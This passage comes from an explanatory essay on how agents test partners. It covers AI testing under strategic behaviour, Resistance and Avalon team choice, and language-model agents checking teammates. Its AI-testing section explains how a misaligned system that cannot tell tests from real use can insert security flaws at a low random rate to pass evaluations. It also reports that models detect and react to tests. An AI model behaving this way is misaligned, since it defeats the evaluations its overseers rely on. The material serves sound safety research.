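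A partner may have legitimate secrets, and Kovařík and colleagues list trade secrets among the obstacles to simulation. The partner might also supply false code, or change the code after sharing it. In their model, simulation is perfectly reliable and only one player can do it.

### Seeing the odds but not the choice

A program may make random choices that no copy can reproduce. Running a copy many times then shows how often the program betrays trust, but not what it will do next time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation can lose its benefit when it reveals only how often the program makes each choice.

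In the smaller game, an agent that has already paid for a simulation will trust any program that is honest at least two-thirds of the time, since it breaks even at two-thirds. The partner can therefore replace an honest program with one that is honest exactly two-thirds of the time, and earn 6.67 on average instead of 5. But the agent then earns nothing on average from trusting, so it cannot recover the 1 it paid to simulate. It stops simulating, and in the only remaining equilibrium it walks away. The 2024 paper proves that this kind of simulation never helps in games where the partner sees the agent's move before choosing its own.

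Adding an option of partial trust can restore the benefit. In the paper's example, full trust earns Alice $20,000 or loses her $100,000, while partial trust earns her $10,000 or loses her $25,000. The program acting for her partner, Bob, cannot tell which she has chosen. If a simulation shows that the program is honest less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worth much less to Bob, so he has a reason to keep it at least that honest. At 88 per cent, full trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average, more than the $2,000 cost of the simulation. Bob still occasionally submits a program that always steals, but he does so less often when simulation is cheaper.

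### Tests that look like real use

Simulation also fails if the copy can tell that it is a copy. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyzes what a tester can achieve by keeping an AI system uncertain about this.

The tester must decide whether to use a system that may be misaligned, meaning its goal conflicts with the tester's. On each task, the system can act well or badly. In real use, a good action is worth G to the tester and a bad one is worth −1. A misaligned system gets R for acting badly in real use, −1 for acting well, and 0 if the tester never uses it. Tests affect its payoff only by influencing whether the tester uses it.

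A misaligned system that could recognise tests would act well in all of them and misbehave only on real tasks, so the tester would learn nothing from a perfect record. Chen and colleagues instead let the tester make tests look exactly like real tasks and induce what game theorists call imperfect recall by erasing the system's memory after each test. The system may know how many tests there are, but it cannot tell whether it is in one, so it has to act well with the same probability, q, in tests and real tasks.

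Suppose the tester runs N tests and uses the system only if it acts well in all of them. A misaligned system passes with probability q^N, and real use is then worth R(1 − q) − q to it. It does best by maximising

q^N × [R − (R + 1)q]

which gives

q = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The system would never reach real use if it always acted badly, but it would gain nothing from real use if it always acted well, so it acts badly only some of the time. This helps the tester in two ways. The system sometimes acts badly in a test and is caught, which Chen and colleagues call screening. If it passes, it still acts well some of the time in real use, which they call disciplining. The table shows both effects for R = 9.

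| Number of tests | Chance of acting well on each task (%) | Chance of passing every test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 75 | 24 |
| 10 | 82 | 13 |
| 50 | 88 | 0.2 |

If half of all systems are misaligned, a system that passes ten out of ten tests has about a 12 per cent chance of being misaligned. With enough tests, the tester can identify misaligned systems almost perfectly.

A tester may also prefer using a misaligned system to rejecting it, if the system acts well most of the time. With R = 9, a misaligned system will act well up to 90 per cent of the time before it would rather not be used. If the tester sets a pass mark just below 90 per cent and runs a very large number of tests, the system will act well just often enough to pass. If G is 1, using it is then worth about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the tester, compared with 0 for rejecting it.

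This second policy works only if the tester can commit to it. If the tester would gain from using a system even after learning that it is misaligned, the tester has no reason to reject a system that fails the test, so the system has no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the tester can at most screen out misaligned systems.

Erasing memory matters most for testers who cannot commit. If the system remembers earlier tasks, they could still keep it unsure whether a task is real by choosing the number of tests at random. But in the last round in which real use could begin, a misaligned system would know that the task was real and would certainly act badly. Testers who foresee this would not start real use in that round unless misalignment was already unlikely enough for them to accept the risk. Chen and colleagues prove that tests are then useless, and testers can rely only on their prior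 belief about whether the system is aligned.

### A thousand tests

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares a system of fixed type with one that chooses how to behave. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no deliberate security flaw, uses it 10,000 times. The prior probability that the assistant is misaligned is 50 per cent.

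If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1 per cent, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that chooses its own rate, and cannot tell tests from real use, does best by inserting a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, so a clean record reduces the probability of misalignment only to about 27 per cent. If it passes, it inserts about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses, compared with 100 at the fixed rate.

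With 10,000 tests, the chance of passing would still be about 37 per cent, but the expected number of flaws would fall to one. More tests improve the assistant's behaviour here without making misalignment easier to detect. In Chen and colleagues' model, more tests also make misalignment easier to detect, because acting well lowers a misaligned system's payoff and it therefore keeps a minimum rate of bad behaviour. In the coding example, the assistant gets 0 for secure code, the same as for not being used, so it can be as careful as the tests require.

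Both results depend on the tests being realistic. Chen and colleagues show that a tester can still screen out misaligned systems that have some information about whether they are being tested, provided that anything they might observe in real use also has a reasonable chance of appearing in a test. If some observations occur only in real use, adding tests may not help at all. The tester must also be able to recognise bad behaviour, which is realistic for a mathematical proof but less so for a long-term plan whose faults may take years to appear. Chen and colleagues add that running a system repeatedly with an altered memory may be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

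Current models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that all 12 models they examined distinguished records of the two well above chance, and that each major company's newest model did so better than its older ones.

This ability does not always lead to better behaviour in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results substantially. A tester therefore has to consider both whether a model recognises a test and what it takes the test to measure.

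## Choosing teams to expose spies in hidden-role games

In the party game The Resistance, players agree in public on who will go on each mission, and everyone learns the result. Each mission is both a real attempt to win and a test of the people on it. The hidden spies know this, so a player cannot hide the test from them as someone testing an AI system could. Because several people usually go on a mission together, a failure may not show which of them caused it.

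### Missions and sabotage

In the five-player game, three players are loyal and two are spies. The spies know everyone's role, while loyal players know only their own. There are up to five missions, for teams of two, three, two, three and three players. A leader proposes a team and all five players vote on it openly. If most of them reject it, the next player proposes a team. The spies win if five proposals in a row are rejected.

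Each member of an approved team secretly plays a success or sabotage card. Loyal players must play success, but a spy may play either, and one sabotage card makes the mission fail. The loyal side wins after three successes, and the spies win after three failures.

Avalon is a variant with special roles. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the spies are. If the loyal side completes three missions, a spy called the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin, and the spies win if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to steer the others away from the spies without appearing to know too much.

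### One suspect or two

Suppose a loyal player leads the first mission and must choose a team of two. The other players, A, B, C and D, include two spies, so there are six equally likely pairs of spies. Each of the four is in three of these pairs and is therefore a spy with probability 1/2. For now, assume spies always sabotage.

If the leader goes with A, the mission fails only if A is a spy, so either result reveals A's role. If the leader sends A and B instead, the mission fails unless the spies are C and D. A failure shows that at least one of A and B is a spy, but each of them belongs to three of the five remaining pairs, so each one's probability of being a spy rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

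| First team | Chance that the mission succeeds | Chance that A is a spy after a failure | Chance that the loyal side wins the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| leader and A | 1/2 | 1 | 5/6 |
| A and B | 1/6 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

The last column assumes that the leader also picks the best team for every later mission and that the others always approve it. If A proves loyal, the leader cannot lose. The leader and A can safely carry out the third mission, and each time they add an untested player to form a team of three, that player is the only one being tested. If A proves to be a spy, the leader still wins two times in three.

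A good probe is a team whose failure would leave only one suspect. Here the better probe is also the team more likely to succeed, so the leader gets the information without lowering the chance of success. A team of three is harder to learn from because, if the leader takes both A and B, a failure again leaves two suspects, unless an earlier mission has cleared one of them.

Players also see how many sabotage cards a team played. If both spies always sabotaged, two cards would expose them both. A single card would mean that exactly one of A and B was a spy, so the probability that each is a spy would return to 1/2. Sending A and B would then be as good an opening as going with A. But if two spies on the same team always leave the sabotage to one of them, the count adds no information and the figures in the table hold.

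If a loyal leader's mission with A fails, the leader knows that A is a spy, but the other two loyal players don't. With no other information, they see a 0.6 chance that the leader is a spy and the same chance for A, and A can accuse the leader. If both spies vote against a team, all three loyal players must vote for it, so the leader's knowledge is useful only if the other two believe it.

Two ambiguous failures can together clear someone. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players, two of whom are spies. Alice and Bob fail one mission, and Carol and Dave fail another. Each team must include one spy, so Eve is certainly loyal. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this, and the sample answer gave every player, including Eve, a probability of 0.5.

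### Spies who let a mission succeed

A spy can also play a success card to avoid suspicion. Suppose a spy lets a mission succeed with probability q, and the leader goes with A. A failure still proves that A is a spy, because loyal players cannot sabotage. But after a success, the probability that A is a spy is

(½ × q) ÷ (½ + ½ × q) = q/(1 + q)

| q | Chance that the mission succeeds | Chance that A is a spy after a success | Information gain (bits) |
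|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

A failure by a team of two suspects, A and B, is ambiguous for any value of q. If each spy decides independently, the probability that A is a spy after the team fails is (3 + q)/(5 + q), which never exceeds two-thirds.

Spies have the most reason to avoid sabotaging missions that would identify them. A spy who sabotages a two-person mission with a loyal partner reveals himself to that partner. If he sabotages a three-person mission with two loyal partners, each partner still has two suspects. A cautious spy might therefore let 80 per cent of two-person missions succeed but sabotage every three-person mission. The leader would then expect to learn only 0.11 bits from a mission with A, compared with 0.65 bits from one with A and B. The two-person mission has become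 a poor test, but it now succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues call this effect disciplining.

The rules limit this kind of imitation. Spies in The Resistance can let only two missions succeed, because a third success loses them the game. In Avalon, they can still win after a third success if the Assassin correctly guesses which player is Merlin.

### Planning with beliefs

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, an agent that plays five-player Avalon. DeepRole assigns a probability to each of the 60 possible role assignments. After each event, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the strategies it has calculated for every role.

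This update considers each player separately, so after a failed mission it would still leave some probability that everyone on the team was loyal. This is impossible because loyal players always play success, so DeepRole adds a step that sets the probability of impossible assignments to zero.

DeepRole chooses moves using counterfactual regret minimisation, which plays through the coming moves many times and gradually favours the choices that would have turned out better. It looks only a short way ahead, then uses neural networks to estimate each side's chance of winning from the belief at that point.

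Because DeepRole's estimates depend on its belief, a team that is likely to expose a spy gets credit for the later wins this should bring, without a separate reward for information. An informative purchase got credit the same way in the art buyer's Bellman equation. The planner also calculates how the spies should play, including when to let a mission succeed, so it doesn't need to assume a fixed q. The method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) later examined how to compute equilibria for such games, using Avalon as its test.

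DeepRole trained only against itself, then played with people on ProAvalon.com. It didn't read or write chat messages. Serrino and colleagues compared its win rate with that of a person in the same seat.

| Role in the fifth seat | DeepRole with four people (%) | Person with four people (%) | DeepRole with four DeepRoles (%) | Person with four DeepRoles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loyal | 51.4 | 40.3 | 34.4 | 25.6 |
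| spy | 67.4 | 59.7 | 65.6 | 57.8 |
| either | 60.0 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 38.8 |

The first column comes from only 80 games, and its overall lead of 12 points is about twice the standard error. The results with four DeepRoles are more reliable because they come from thousands of games. They show that an agent can beat the average player on the site using only proposals, votes and mission results, without any conversation. When the loyal side lost with DeepRole on it, it was often because DeepRole was wrong about who the spies were.

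Choosing a team can also give away what the chooser knows. In one game that a player recorded, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed teams without spies. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole, playing the Assassin, then correctly identified Merlin. In another game, DeepRole played Merlin and voted against teams without spies, which made it look uninformed.

### Language models that read the evidence

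Agents built on language models can take part in the conversation, but most choose teams more simply than DeepRole. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023) describes an early one whose prompt tells loyal players to aim for a team without spies, and spies to include at least one spy, ideally only one. Neither side is told to consider what the mission would reveal.

Rahimirad and colleagues combined a language model with explicit probabilistic inference in GRAIL, an agent that plays on the loyal side in a six-player version of Avalon with two spies and no special roles. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 online games uses the teams, votes and results so far to estimate how likely each player is to be a spy. A factor graph, which represents how uncertain quantities constrain one another, combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are spies. The language model processes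 the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL uses that output to make a small adjustment to its estimate for each player, and gives the adjustment more weight later in the game.

GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely to be loyal than not. So it interprets the results of missions but never sends a suspect on one to see what happens. In 20 games against each of four kinds of computer opponent, GRAIL won 75 per cent and the full DeepSeek-R1 won 71 per cent, a difference of only three games. But GRAIL wrote less than a tenth as much text. A version that ignored the chat still won 75 per cent with a small language model, so much of GRAIL's success came from inference from teams, votes and results.

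In another test, three copies of an agent and one human teammate played against two human spies. The loyal side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model. The sample is small, and the difference just missed statistical significance. GRAIL's estimates of players' roles also remained less certain for humans than for computer opponents, which suggests that the humans hid their roles better.

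Models that choose teams well are not always good at deception. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play 22 games against each other, including The Resistance, and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. GPT-5-mini was the best loyal player, with a rating of 1296, because it kept spies off the teams it proposed. As a spy, it was in the middle of the ranking, with a rating of 1076. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B had a similar rating as a spy, 1050, but the lowest rating as a loyal player, 603.

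In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 250 five-player games without special roles, in which a program, rather than the agent, chose the teams. The program set the result of each mission and then selected a team to fit it, and language models wrote the players' discussion. One loyal player, the investigator, had to name both spies.

The researchers gave the investigator the rule that follows from the calculation above: after a failed two-person mission with the investigator on it, the partner must be a spy. The model answers named both spies in 84 of the 85 games where this rule applied, and in 149 of the other 165. These rates are somewhat inflated, because a judge that knew the roles helped choose the better of two answers for each round. Mission results alone identified both spies in only 12 of the 250 games, so the investigator usually had to rely on the discussion as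 well.

Saad and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of the games. The best version named both spies in 18 of the 25 remaining games, as did Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol named both in 16. But the training games followed a script in which spies used assigned deceptive tactics, and the model did worse in 20 games played by humans, naming exactly the right two players in 7. The untrained model did so in 4 or 8, depending on the prompt.

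### Checks and questions

Werewolf includes a test that leaves no ambiguity about the culprit. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-player version with three werewolves. The werewolves kill at night, and during the day all surviving players talk and vote on whom to expel. A loyal player called the seer can secretly check whether a particular player is a werewolf. The check is a purely epistemic action, and a werewolf cannot pass it by behaving well. But the seer gets only one check a night and must still convince the others, since a werewolf may claim to be the seer too.

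Gao and colleagues gave language-model players a separate program that tracked the probabilities of everyone's role and offered them as advice. In 200 matched pairs of games, the loyal side won 39 per cent with this advice and 20.5 per cent without it. The reason is unclear, because the players' actions agreed with the program's estimates only about 21 per cent of the time, and giving the advice only to the werewolves helped the loyal side more than giving it only to the loyal players. The program did not estimate what a check or question would reveal.

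An agent for murder mystery games comes closer to choosing probes for their information. In these games, players question each other and then vote on who committed the murder. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning the Unknown*, developed Questum, which decides whom to question by calculating a score for each character:

score = β × past gain + (1 − β) × expected gain

Past gain measures how much earlier questions shortened the list of suspects, with recent rounds weighted most heavily. For expected gain, the language model predicts whether another question would reveal a high, medium or low amount of information, and the program converts that rating to 1, 0 or −1. The constant β sets the relative weight of past and expected gain. Questum also occasionally picks a character at random to avoid settling on one suspect too early.

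In tests on 12 mysteries, players using Questum caught the murderer in about 22 per cent of games, compared with 6 to 13 per cent for three other methods. In games with human players, Questum succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the best alternatives. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Questum also wrote questions and narrowed down suspects differently from the other methods, so the results do not show how much of its advantage came from choosing whom to question.

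Questum has to estimate the expected gain from a question because a character could answer in countless ways. A mission has only a few possible results, so an agent that keeps probabilities for every role, as GRAIL does, could calculate the expected gain from each team. The agent would still need to estimate how often spies let missions succeed, which may depend on the team it chooses.

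## Language-model agents that pay to check a teammate's work

An agent in a working team can often inspect a teammate's work directly, whereas players of The Resistance have to work out who sabotaged a failed mission. Redoing the work to check it takes time and computing power, so a language-model agent must decide whether to check whenever it builds on another agent's code, figures or plan. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used this choice to measure trust, because an agent should spend less on checking a teammate's work the more it trusts that teammate.

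### The escape room

In Chen's game, four agents called A, B, C and D need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows the answer to only one. For the other three parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, check a puzzle or volunteer a password. A check costs one coin and lets the agent solve another agent's puzzle for itself. If it gets the same answer, it is listed as an endorser. If it gets a different answer, that answer is listed beside the old one. A volunteer may use teammates' answers without checking them. A correct password frees every living agent, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, a randomly chosen living agent dies. Each agent starts with four coins, and its score is the number it has left if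 it escapes, or zero if it dies.

Agents A, B and C all run on the model under study, while D follows a script that determines whether its answer is right or wrong. The others never learn directly that D was wrong. They can infer it from a rival answer or from the death of a volunteer, although a death doesn't show which part of the password was wrong.

Under these rules, checking costs an agent more than the coin it pays, because it may die before the next round. Suppose an agent has four coins, is sure of the other parts, and thinks D's answer is right with probability p. If it volunteers at once, it expects to keep 4p coins. If it checks D's answer first and nobody else volunteers in the meantime, it pays one coin and has a one in four chance of dying before the next round, so it expects to keep ¾ × 3 = 2.25 coins. Checking is better only if p is below about 0.56. If waiting carried no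 risk, the limit would be 0.75.

An agent also does best if another agent volunteers, because the volunteer risks a wrong password and gets no extra reward. Hesitation in this game may therefore reflect the incentive to let others go first as well as distrust.

### Fewer checks with a reliable teammate

Some models are more cautious than others, so the number of checks alone does not measure trust. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. Any difference in checking should then come from the model's experience with its teammates.

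The table shows the average number of checks A, B and C made per game in total, and the share of those checks that were on D's puzzle. In the runs with one early mistake, D was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten.

| Model | Checks without memory | Checks with D always right | Checks after one early mistake | Share on D without memory (%) | Share on D after the mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
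| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26 | 22 |

When D was always right, four of the six models made about 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks than their memoryless versions. GPT-5.4-mini made few checks to begin with, and Chen's main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether its decrease was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash made about as many checks as its memoryless version.

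It is odd that this suspicion persists, because distrust usually lasts for lack of evidence against it, as in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment. But an agent that checks a reliable teammate out of suspicion sees a correct answer every time, which should end the suspicion.

The decrease in checks reflects trust in the whole team more than trust in D. The number of checks and D's share of them suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 checked D about 1.0 fewer times per game and the other copies of itself about 2.5 fewer times. For GPT-5.1, D accounted for only about 6 per cent of the decrease. One reason is that the models tended to start with the first two puzzles and reach D's, the fourth, only in later rounds. Once they were escaping quickly, they rarely reached it.

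Chen also considers whether the models had simply learned that checks are expensive. If so, they would have cut back on checks just as much when D made mistakes, but most did not. The evidence is thin, however. Chen ran only five series of games per model with a reliable D and ten for each pattern of mistakes, and all six models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

### After a mistake

After D made one early mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more of their checks on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro also went back to making as many checks as its memoryless version, even though D gave ten correct answers in a row. Claude Opus 4.6 made more checks than when D was always right, but only a quarter of its checks were on D, so most of the extra ones went to teammates that had done nothing wrong.

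Chen describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same way, but the model's figures don't support this. It averaged 2.19 checks per game after the mistake and 2.20 when D was always right, and about the same share of those checks were on D in both cases. On these averages, the mistake had no lasting effect on how the model checked.

An agent that knows which teammate is at fault can spend less by concentrating its checks on that teammate. But when a volunteer dies after using three unchecked answers, the survivors have three suspects, much as loyal players have several after an ambiguous mission. Checking everybody is then reasonable, at least until a competing answer shows who is at fault.

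The timing of mistakes also mattered. When D was wrong in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57 per cent of its later checks at D. When D was wrong in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24 per cent, the same as with no mistakes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. An agent that only counted mistakes would have treated the two records alike, and one that gave more weight to recent evidence would have been more suspicious after the spread-out mistakes. Chen suggests that the models carry trust from game to game as a short story about each teammate, and that two mistakes in a row fit the story "D is unreliable" better than two separate ones. Two mistakes in a row may also be easier to trace to D, because agents that have just seen a password fail are likely to be checking when the next mistake comes.

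Some models directed a smaller share of their checks at D when its mistakes followed a good record, while others directed a larger share. Chen compared mistakes in games 4 and 5, which came after three good games, with mistakes in games 1 and 2, measuring checks over the last three games of each series. Claude Opus 4.6 directed 39 per cent of its checks at D after the later mistakes and 55 per cent after the earlier ones. The share was higher after the later mistakes for GPT-5.1 (92 per cent, against 82 after the earlier ones) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (43 per cent, against 21).

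### The cost of never deciding

The next table shows what each model's policy earned. The last two columns combine all the series in which D made mistakes. A death counts as indecision if it happened because nobody volunteered.

| Model | Coins kept with D always right | Coins kept with D wrong in games 1 and 2 | Survival (%) | Deaths from indecision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 84 | 68 |
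| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 1.92 | 74 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.44 | 2.38 | 75 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 84 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 83 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.69 | 44 | 99 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst in every condition. With a reliable D, each of its agents spent about 1.9 coins per game on checks and lost about 1.2 more by dying with coins unspent. In the series with mistakes, only 1 per cent of its deaths came from a wrong password. Checking prevented almost all the deaths it can prevent, but the delay it added caused many more deaths.

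Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible would not make a team safe when delay is dangerous. The game supports this, but its penalty for delay is unusually harsh. A team of agents reviewing a contract might lose an hour by checking everything, without endangering any member. With a milder penalty for delay, Gemini 2.5 Flash might have lost little more than its coins by checking as much as it did.

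A model could also do well without learning to trust. When D was reliable, GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking much less than either Claude model but kept more coins, because it had made so few checks from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, but fell to fifth place when D began with two mistakes. The best policy depends on how often teammates fail.

### Checking for the answer and checking to learn

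A check in the escape room gives the agent both an answer it needs for the password and evidence about the teammate who supplied that answer. An agent that cared only about the current game could make exactly the same checks as one planning for the next ten. Chen's results therefore show how experience changes the amount of checking, but not whether any model checked a teammate's answer in order to learn about the teammate.

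The timing of checks could show whether an agent is checking to learn about D or only to get the answer. Evidence about D is more useful when many games remain, so an agent that probes should check more in the first game of a long series than in a game it knows to be the only one. Its checks should then fall quickly as it learns whether D can be trusted. An agent that wants only the answer would check equally often in the first game of a series and in a single game. Averages over whole series hide this difference because the later games, in which the agent already knows D well, outweigh the first.

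Another way to separate the motives would be to let agents pay to see D's answer to a puzzle they have already solved. This would work like the known-answer tests that requesters give crowd workers. D's answer would add nothing to the password, so an agent would have no reason to buy it except to learn about D.

### Judging a record that is already there

An agent also has to interpret the evidence it gets. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this skill separately in *Epistemic Context Learning* by giving models a ready-made history of five earlier questions and four peers' answers to them. The model then answered a new question with the same peers' help. In the harder version, one peer was always right and the other three defended wrong answers. The model named the most trustworthy peer from the history alone before seeing the new question.

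The history did not show which answers were right, so the model had to judge them itself. The old questions therefore worked like gold questions only for a model that knew the answers. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, most models picked the reliable peer more than 90 per cent of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini still picked it about 90 per cent of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, did so only 40 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

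When the peers gave answers without their reasoning, knowing from the history whom to trust raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the GPQA questions from 87.5 to 97.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues then reversed the peers' behaviour on the final question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong and another peer was right. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 35 per cent, compared with 90 per cent with no peers. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85 to 75 per cent. These figures come from just 40 questions, but the drop for Gemini 3 Flash is too large to be chance.

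A partner who behaves well to cheat later would exploit this reliance. The models in this experiment could not ask the trusted peer another question or pay to verify its answer. They could still work out the answer themselves, and Gemini 3 Flash could evidently work out many of the answers it gave up. An agent can guard against a sudden change by still checking a trusted partner occasionally, as Bragg's software kept testing crowd workers who had done well.

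### Identifying the saboteur and still losing the deal

An agent benefits from correct beliefs about others only if it acts on them. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied this in repeated negotiations between five agents, one of which secretly wanted the talks to fail. The agents had to settle five issues with four options each. They took turns proposing deals, and a deal passed if at least four agents accepted it. A game ended without agreement if no deal passed within 15 rounds. The same agents played 20 games in a series, and each series was run ten times.

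After each game, every agent scored its trust in each of the others from 0 to 1, and only these scores carried over to the next game. In one version, the model counted good and bad observations of each party, and a formula turned the counts into a score:

trust = (good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2)

A stranger's score starts at 0.5, and six good observations and two bad ones raise it to 0.7. The system gradually reduces the weight of old observations. In two other versions, the model scored the parties itself, using fixed criteria in one and its own criteria in the other.

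The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game of the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments, depending on the model and method. But giving agents the scores without advice on how to use them never significantly raised the rate of agreement. Between 47 and 64.5 per cent of these games ended without a deal, although every game had at least one possible deal that met all the honest parties' minimum terms and did not need the saboteur's vote.

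Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures in the main setting were near misses. In about 90 per cent of them, an acceptable proposal failed because the saboteur and one honest agent bargaining hard for better terms both rejected it. If the saboteur is certain to vote no, each honest agent's vote decides the result. The agents that blocked these deals usually distrusted the saboteur, but in only 0.8 per cent of cases they noticed that their own vote was decisive.

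Sarker and colleagues also gave agents instructions on using trust in proposals and votes. In a setting with only one hard bargainer, Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 45.5 per cent of games with neither scores nor instructions. The rate fell to 35.5 per cent with the formula's scores alone, but rose to 66 per cent when the researchers replayed those same scores to agents that had the instructions. With the instructions but every score fixed at 0.5, the rate was only 49 per cent, so the instructions needed real information to work. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less and often noted its trust scores without using them.

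The usual calculation of whether to probe assumes that an agent will make the best choice once it has the evidence. An agent that identifies a saboteur and then votes as before has wasted whatever it paid for testing. A designer should therefore find out whether agents act on what they already know before giving them more ways to test each other.

### Paying for a teammate's benefit

In the escape room, the agent that checks a puzzle pays the full coin itself, but its endorsement helps everyone who might use that answer. Suppose a check is worth 0.6 coins to each of three agents. Together they gain 1.8 coins, but none would pay 1 coin for it alone. A team of self-interested agents can therefore test its members too little, even if each agent values information correctly.

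Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this problem with a game in which the information an agent pays for directly helps only its teammate. Each of two agents must choose from options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, that agent pays k for a query and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering an easy question. It can then post a warning. An agent earns 0.15 for a correct final choice, and both earn 0.50 if both choose correctly. An agent that tests a newcomer for the whole team faces the same incentives, although the query in this game is not a probe because it reveals a fact about the teammate's task rather than about the teammate.

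If both agents query and warn each other, each earns 0.65 − k. If neither does, each earns 0.35, assuming it takes the option that looks best, which is unsafe by design. Querying is therefore better for the pair as long as k is below 0.30. But an agent whose teammate queries can instead answer the easy question, use the teammate's warning and earn 0.50, so it does better by querying only if k is below 0.15. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At k = 0.20, for example, two agents that query earn 0.45 each, but either could earn 0.50 by leaving the query to the other.

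GPT-5.6 Sol queried 99 per cent of the time at a price of 0.15, 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4 per cent at 0.40, so it often queried at prices where a selfish agent would have stopped. Claude Fable 5 queried only 56 per cent of the time when queries were free and 6 per cent at 0.15.

Malenfant then replaced the teammate with a script and varied the focal agent's share of the team's reward. Querying increased the agent's own payoff only if its share exceeded 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol started querying almost exactly at this threshold. Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so reduced its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both could correctly identify which choice would earn them more, and in their explanations they sometimes prioritised keeping the teammate safe.

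Claude Fable 5 hardly ever paid to check in one version of the game and almost always did in the other. Designers should not infer from a single setting how willing agents are to test teammates on each other's behalf.

Rewarding agents only for results can also stop them from querying. Malenfant automatically optimised the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1. The pair's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the rate of queries fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The optimised instructions relied on the unsafe option always looking best. When Malenfant made appearance unrelated to safety, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when the unsafe option always looked worst, it fell to zero. Similarly, a team that has learned that a colleague is always right may stop checking that colleague's work and have no warning when the colleague is no longer reliable.

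### Suspecting a hidden motive

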